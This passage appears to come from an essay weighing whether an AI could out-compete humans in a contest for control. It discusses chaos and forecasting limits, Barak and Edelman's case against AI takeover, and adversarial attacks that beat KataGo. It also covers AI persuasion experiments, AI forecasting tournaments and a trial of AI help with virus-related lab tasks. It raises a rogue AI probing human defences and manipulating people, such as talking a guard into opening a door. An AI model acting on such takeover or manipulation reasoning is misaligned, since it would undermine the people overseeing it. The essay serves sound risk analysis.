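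The argument that the world has a low ceiling on skill rests on chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow until they make a forecast useless. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Someone who measures today's weather a thousand times more precisely can forecast about 20 days further ahead, because it takes about ten doublings for the error to grow a thousandfold. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40 days. To forecast a year further ahead, she would need to measure about 10^55 times more precisely. So even vastly better data and calculation improve foresight only modestly. Lee suspects that wars, elections and cultural change are also too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict and control perfectly.

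The case for a high ceiling on skill starts from the number of possible actions, which is far greater in the world than on a chessboard. People can invent tools and deceive each other about what they are doing. They can also often control an outcome without predicting the events that affect it. A farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain next August can dig a pond to store water. Someone who can forecast only two days ahead, but does so better than her rivals, can use that advantage again each day.

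Plans that survive surprises, however, tend to be simple and leave a wide margin for error, so a less intelligent opponent can often think of them too. The farmer's neighbour can also dig a pond. Chaos therefore limits elaborate strategy more than it limits inventing things or breaking into computers. We are probably much closer to the limit of what is possible in predicting next year's election than in designing weapons or finding flaws in software. An AI that could choose its approach would have good reason to avoid relying on distant predictions.

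### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Barak and Edelman turned the argument from chaos into a case against AI taking control. They accepted that AI would surpass humans in many fields, including hacking and software engineering. But they distinguished short-term goals, which people can evaluate as soon as the work is done, such as designing a bridge, from long-term goals, which take years to evaluate, such as running a company or a country.

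They then argued that the relevant contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and humans helped by short-term AIs. They imagined two firms, one run by an AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They thought the AI-run firm would have little or no advantage, because superior information processing brings diminishing returns as the future becomes less predictable.

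Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests have been cited as evidence that running a large company doesn't reward intelligence as chess does. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. If intelligence mattered as much in running a company as it does in chess, boards would presumably hire cleverer people. But boards also look for charm, stamina and connections, and the data cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside that range, especially one that could also be charming.

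Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could train such a system by rewarding it only at the end of a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps but only about 0.004% survive 1,000, so the system hardly ever receives a useful reward. Chess programs can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world.

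This was a reasonable view in 2022, when training by trial and reward had achieved little outside games. Since then, METR has measured AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best systems, that length has grown from minutes to many hours, so long chains of steps have proved less of an obstacle than this view implied. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and someone can check the result when the work is finished. In Barak and Edelman's terms, they are short-term goals, even when they take many hours. Progress on them doesn't show that an AI could outdo a human executive over ten years, with rivals responding to every decision.

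Research on forecasting tests the claim about horizons more directly. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. They found that superforecasters, the best in the field, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Everyone's forecasts get worse with distance, as Barak and Edelman said, but more skilled forecasters could still predict further ahead, so most people's forecasts about the coming year are evidently less accurate than they could be.

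### Superhuman players with holes in their game

A fortress in chess is a position that the side with fewer pieces can hold indefinitely because the other side can't break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example that a beginner can understand. White has extra pieces but can't make progress as long as Black keeps moving his king and doesn't capture White's rooks. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White, and Leela Chess Zero does no better. Stockfish's evaluation changes only when its search goes far enough ahead to reach a draw under the rule that limits play to fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

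According to a comment on the post, the developers haven't made fortresses a priority because they are rare. Every change to Stockfish must pass a series of games between versions, and detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a version that judged fortresses correctly but was slightly weaker overall.

The weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, was much more serious. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves, and training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which was already enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million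 positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs at ordinary Go. Elo ratings can't describe this, since the attacker would need a higher rating than KataGo and a lower one than amateurs KataGo would easily beat.

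A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports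 how one of the attacks fared when KataGo searched further. Each row of the table gives the results of an attacker trained to beat defences of that kind:

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, trained on examples of the attack, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
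| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against an attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, but none removed the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against an attack it had already faced took relatively little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But new variants kept working, even though a human would have found them no harder to stop than the old ones. One attacker also found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did less well when KataGo searched further.

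A program can have such a weakness and still nearly always win, because the weakness matters only in games where it comes up. If that happens once in 10,000 games of ordinary play, the program's results will hardly change. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited its weakness before them. Stockfish's mistake about fortresses affects its results even less, because at worst it usually turns a win into a draw.

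People fighting a rogue AI might therefore lose even if it had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Their best chance of finding the weakness would be to practise against a copy of the AI, as Wang's team did with KataGo, which is another reason why access to a copy matters. They would also have to find it before the contest was over. An AI could search for weaknesses in human defences by the same method, and we have no reason to think that our defences have fewer of them than KataGo.

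### Persuasion, forecasting and laboratory work

Nobody has measured a contest for control between people and an AI. But researchers have compared people and AI systems at persuasion and forecasting, two skills that such a contest might require, and have tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work.

Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would help much with manipulation, and suggested trying to talk a dog out of a bone. Hackenburg and colleagues tried people instead, in experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Participants in the first three studies rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. They also offered the skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. AI changed people's opinions more than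 every group of humans did:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a fourth study, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, it raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

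The AI's lead seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In chess, by contrast, Stockfish makes one move at a time and wins because its moves are better. Speed and volume would still matter outside the experiment, because few real opponents would agree to such limits.

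The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. The study is good evidence that AI can outdo expert humans at changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation, but it doesn't show that an AI could talk a guard into opening a door, or keep thousands of people loyal to a plan while others argued against it.

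AI has caught up quickly in forecasting. A bot run by the forecasting site Metaculus came 37th of 551 in the site's summer 2025 tournament, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. *FutureEval Spring Results* found that the professionals still beat the bots that spring in a contest with 297 scored questions. Outside developers ran 111 of those bots and Metaculus ran another 62. But on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants.

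These results may slightly overstate AI's forecasting ability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own questions. But Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* points out that the institute last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions.

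Volume is again an important part of the explanation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Developers can also give a system only the information available before some past event, have it forecast the event, then change its instructions and try again. This gives the system some of the advantage that chess programs get from replaying a position.

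Planning requires more than predicting what will happen, though, because a planner has to know what would happen if she did one thing rather than another, as a chess player does when she compares two moves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions, and experts thought the systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters. The tournaments also asked about events the forecasters weren't trying to cause, and nobody was trying to mislead them about the answers.

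The evidence from laboratories is less favourable to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Such models had outscored experts on written biology tests, so one might have expected them to help a lot.

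In the group with AI, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits Lee's view that knowledge and reasoning are often not the bottleneck, since a novice also needs manual skill and has to recognize when the advice is wrong.

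But the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Later models may help more. The trial also measured only what novices could do with an AI's advice, whereas an AI could try to hire professionals to do laboratory work.
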